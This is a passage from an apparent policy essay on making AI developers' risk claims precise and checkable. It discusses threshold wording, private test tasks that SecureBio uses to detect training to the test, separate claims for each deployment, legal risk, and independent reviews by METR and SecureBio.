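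That is a strong reason to separate what a developer claims from what it promises to do. "The gain is less than six points" is a claim about a model and the people who use it, while "We will stop if the gain is larger" is a promise. A developer can loosen the promise without making the claim vaguer. Anthropic loosened its promises in version 3, for example by introducing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't regard as hard commitments. It could have done this and still defined "low" and "very low".

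The author also argues that vague-looking policies can have a large effect, and believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without the policy. Part of the original idea was that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. But outsiders can embarrass a company for missing a standard only if the standard is clear enough for them to tell that the company missed it.

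Cut-offs go out of date, but a developer can revise them openly before the next round of tests. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its interpretation after registering it, as long as it acknowledges the change. It is harder to stop developers from training models to pass a particular test. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the others. It gives developers only overall statistics, so they can't identify particular tasks and train for them.

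### Many uses, and the risk of being sued

A general-purpose model is used in many contexts, but a developer can make a separate claim for each way it provides the model. It might make one for the public chatbot, another for trusted biologists who can use the model without filters, and a third for its own staff. A single trial without safeguards could support all three if the developer also had evidence about the filters. Listing these claims might also help the developer notice a group it had forgotten, such as the Anthropic contractors whose bioweapon filters were off.

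Separate claims don't work for a model that anybody can download, because the developer can't control how people use or modify it. McCaslin and colleagues ask all developers to forecast how much performance could improve over three to six months, and they want developers of downloadable models to forecast it over 12 to 24 months as well.

A precise claim could also create legal risk, because it is easier to prove false than a rival's claim of "low risk". The developer can partly protect itself by publishing its evidence and its confidence, since a claim made with 90% confidence allows for error. Vague wording is legally risky too, because a court might consider "no significant uplift" misleading if the developer knew that its trial was too small to detect a doubling. Still, the first company to be precise would take a risk that its competitors avoid, which is a reason for regulators to require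 the same precision from every company.

### Who can hold a developer to its wording

METR's review of the February report shows how outsiders can check a verdict one claim at a time. METR picked out five claims that supported Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. It graded each claim on its reasoning, on whether METR agreed with it and, where applicable, on the information provided. Grading these separately allowed METR to agree that the risk was very low while judging Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR never used its "critical" grade, which was for problems serious enough to make it reject the conclusion.

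The review had limits as an independent check. METR began it in March and finished in late April, when the model had been public for months. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Anthropic still had a veto when METR staff reviewed part of the August report.

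SecureBio's published rules give developers less control. A developer sees the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio controls the analysis and the write-up. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but it discloses the payments and never makes them depend on the results.

Neither organisation can force a developer to accept a review. Anthropic's policy requires one only in certain circumstances, and in February the company said its models didn't yet meet them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can now demand an outside review, but The Next Web reports that it didn't for the August report. thezvi thought it should at least demand one next time.

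In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see whether staff chose a cut-off before or after they knew the results, which readers of a finished report usually can't. The value of the pledges depends on who appoints the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could easily check whether a developer had withdrawn a claim within 14 days of a result it had named in advance, but would have to decide what "low" meant before checking a verdict of "low risk".
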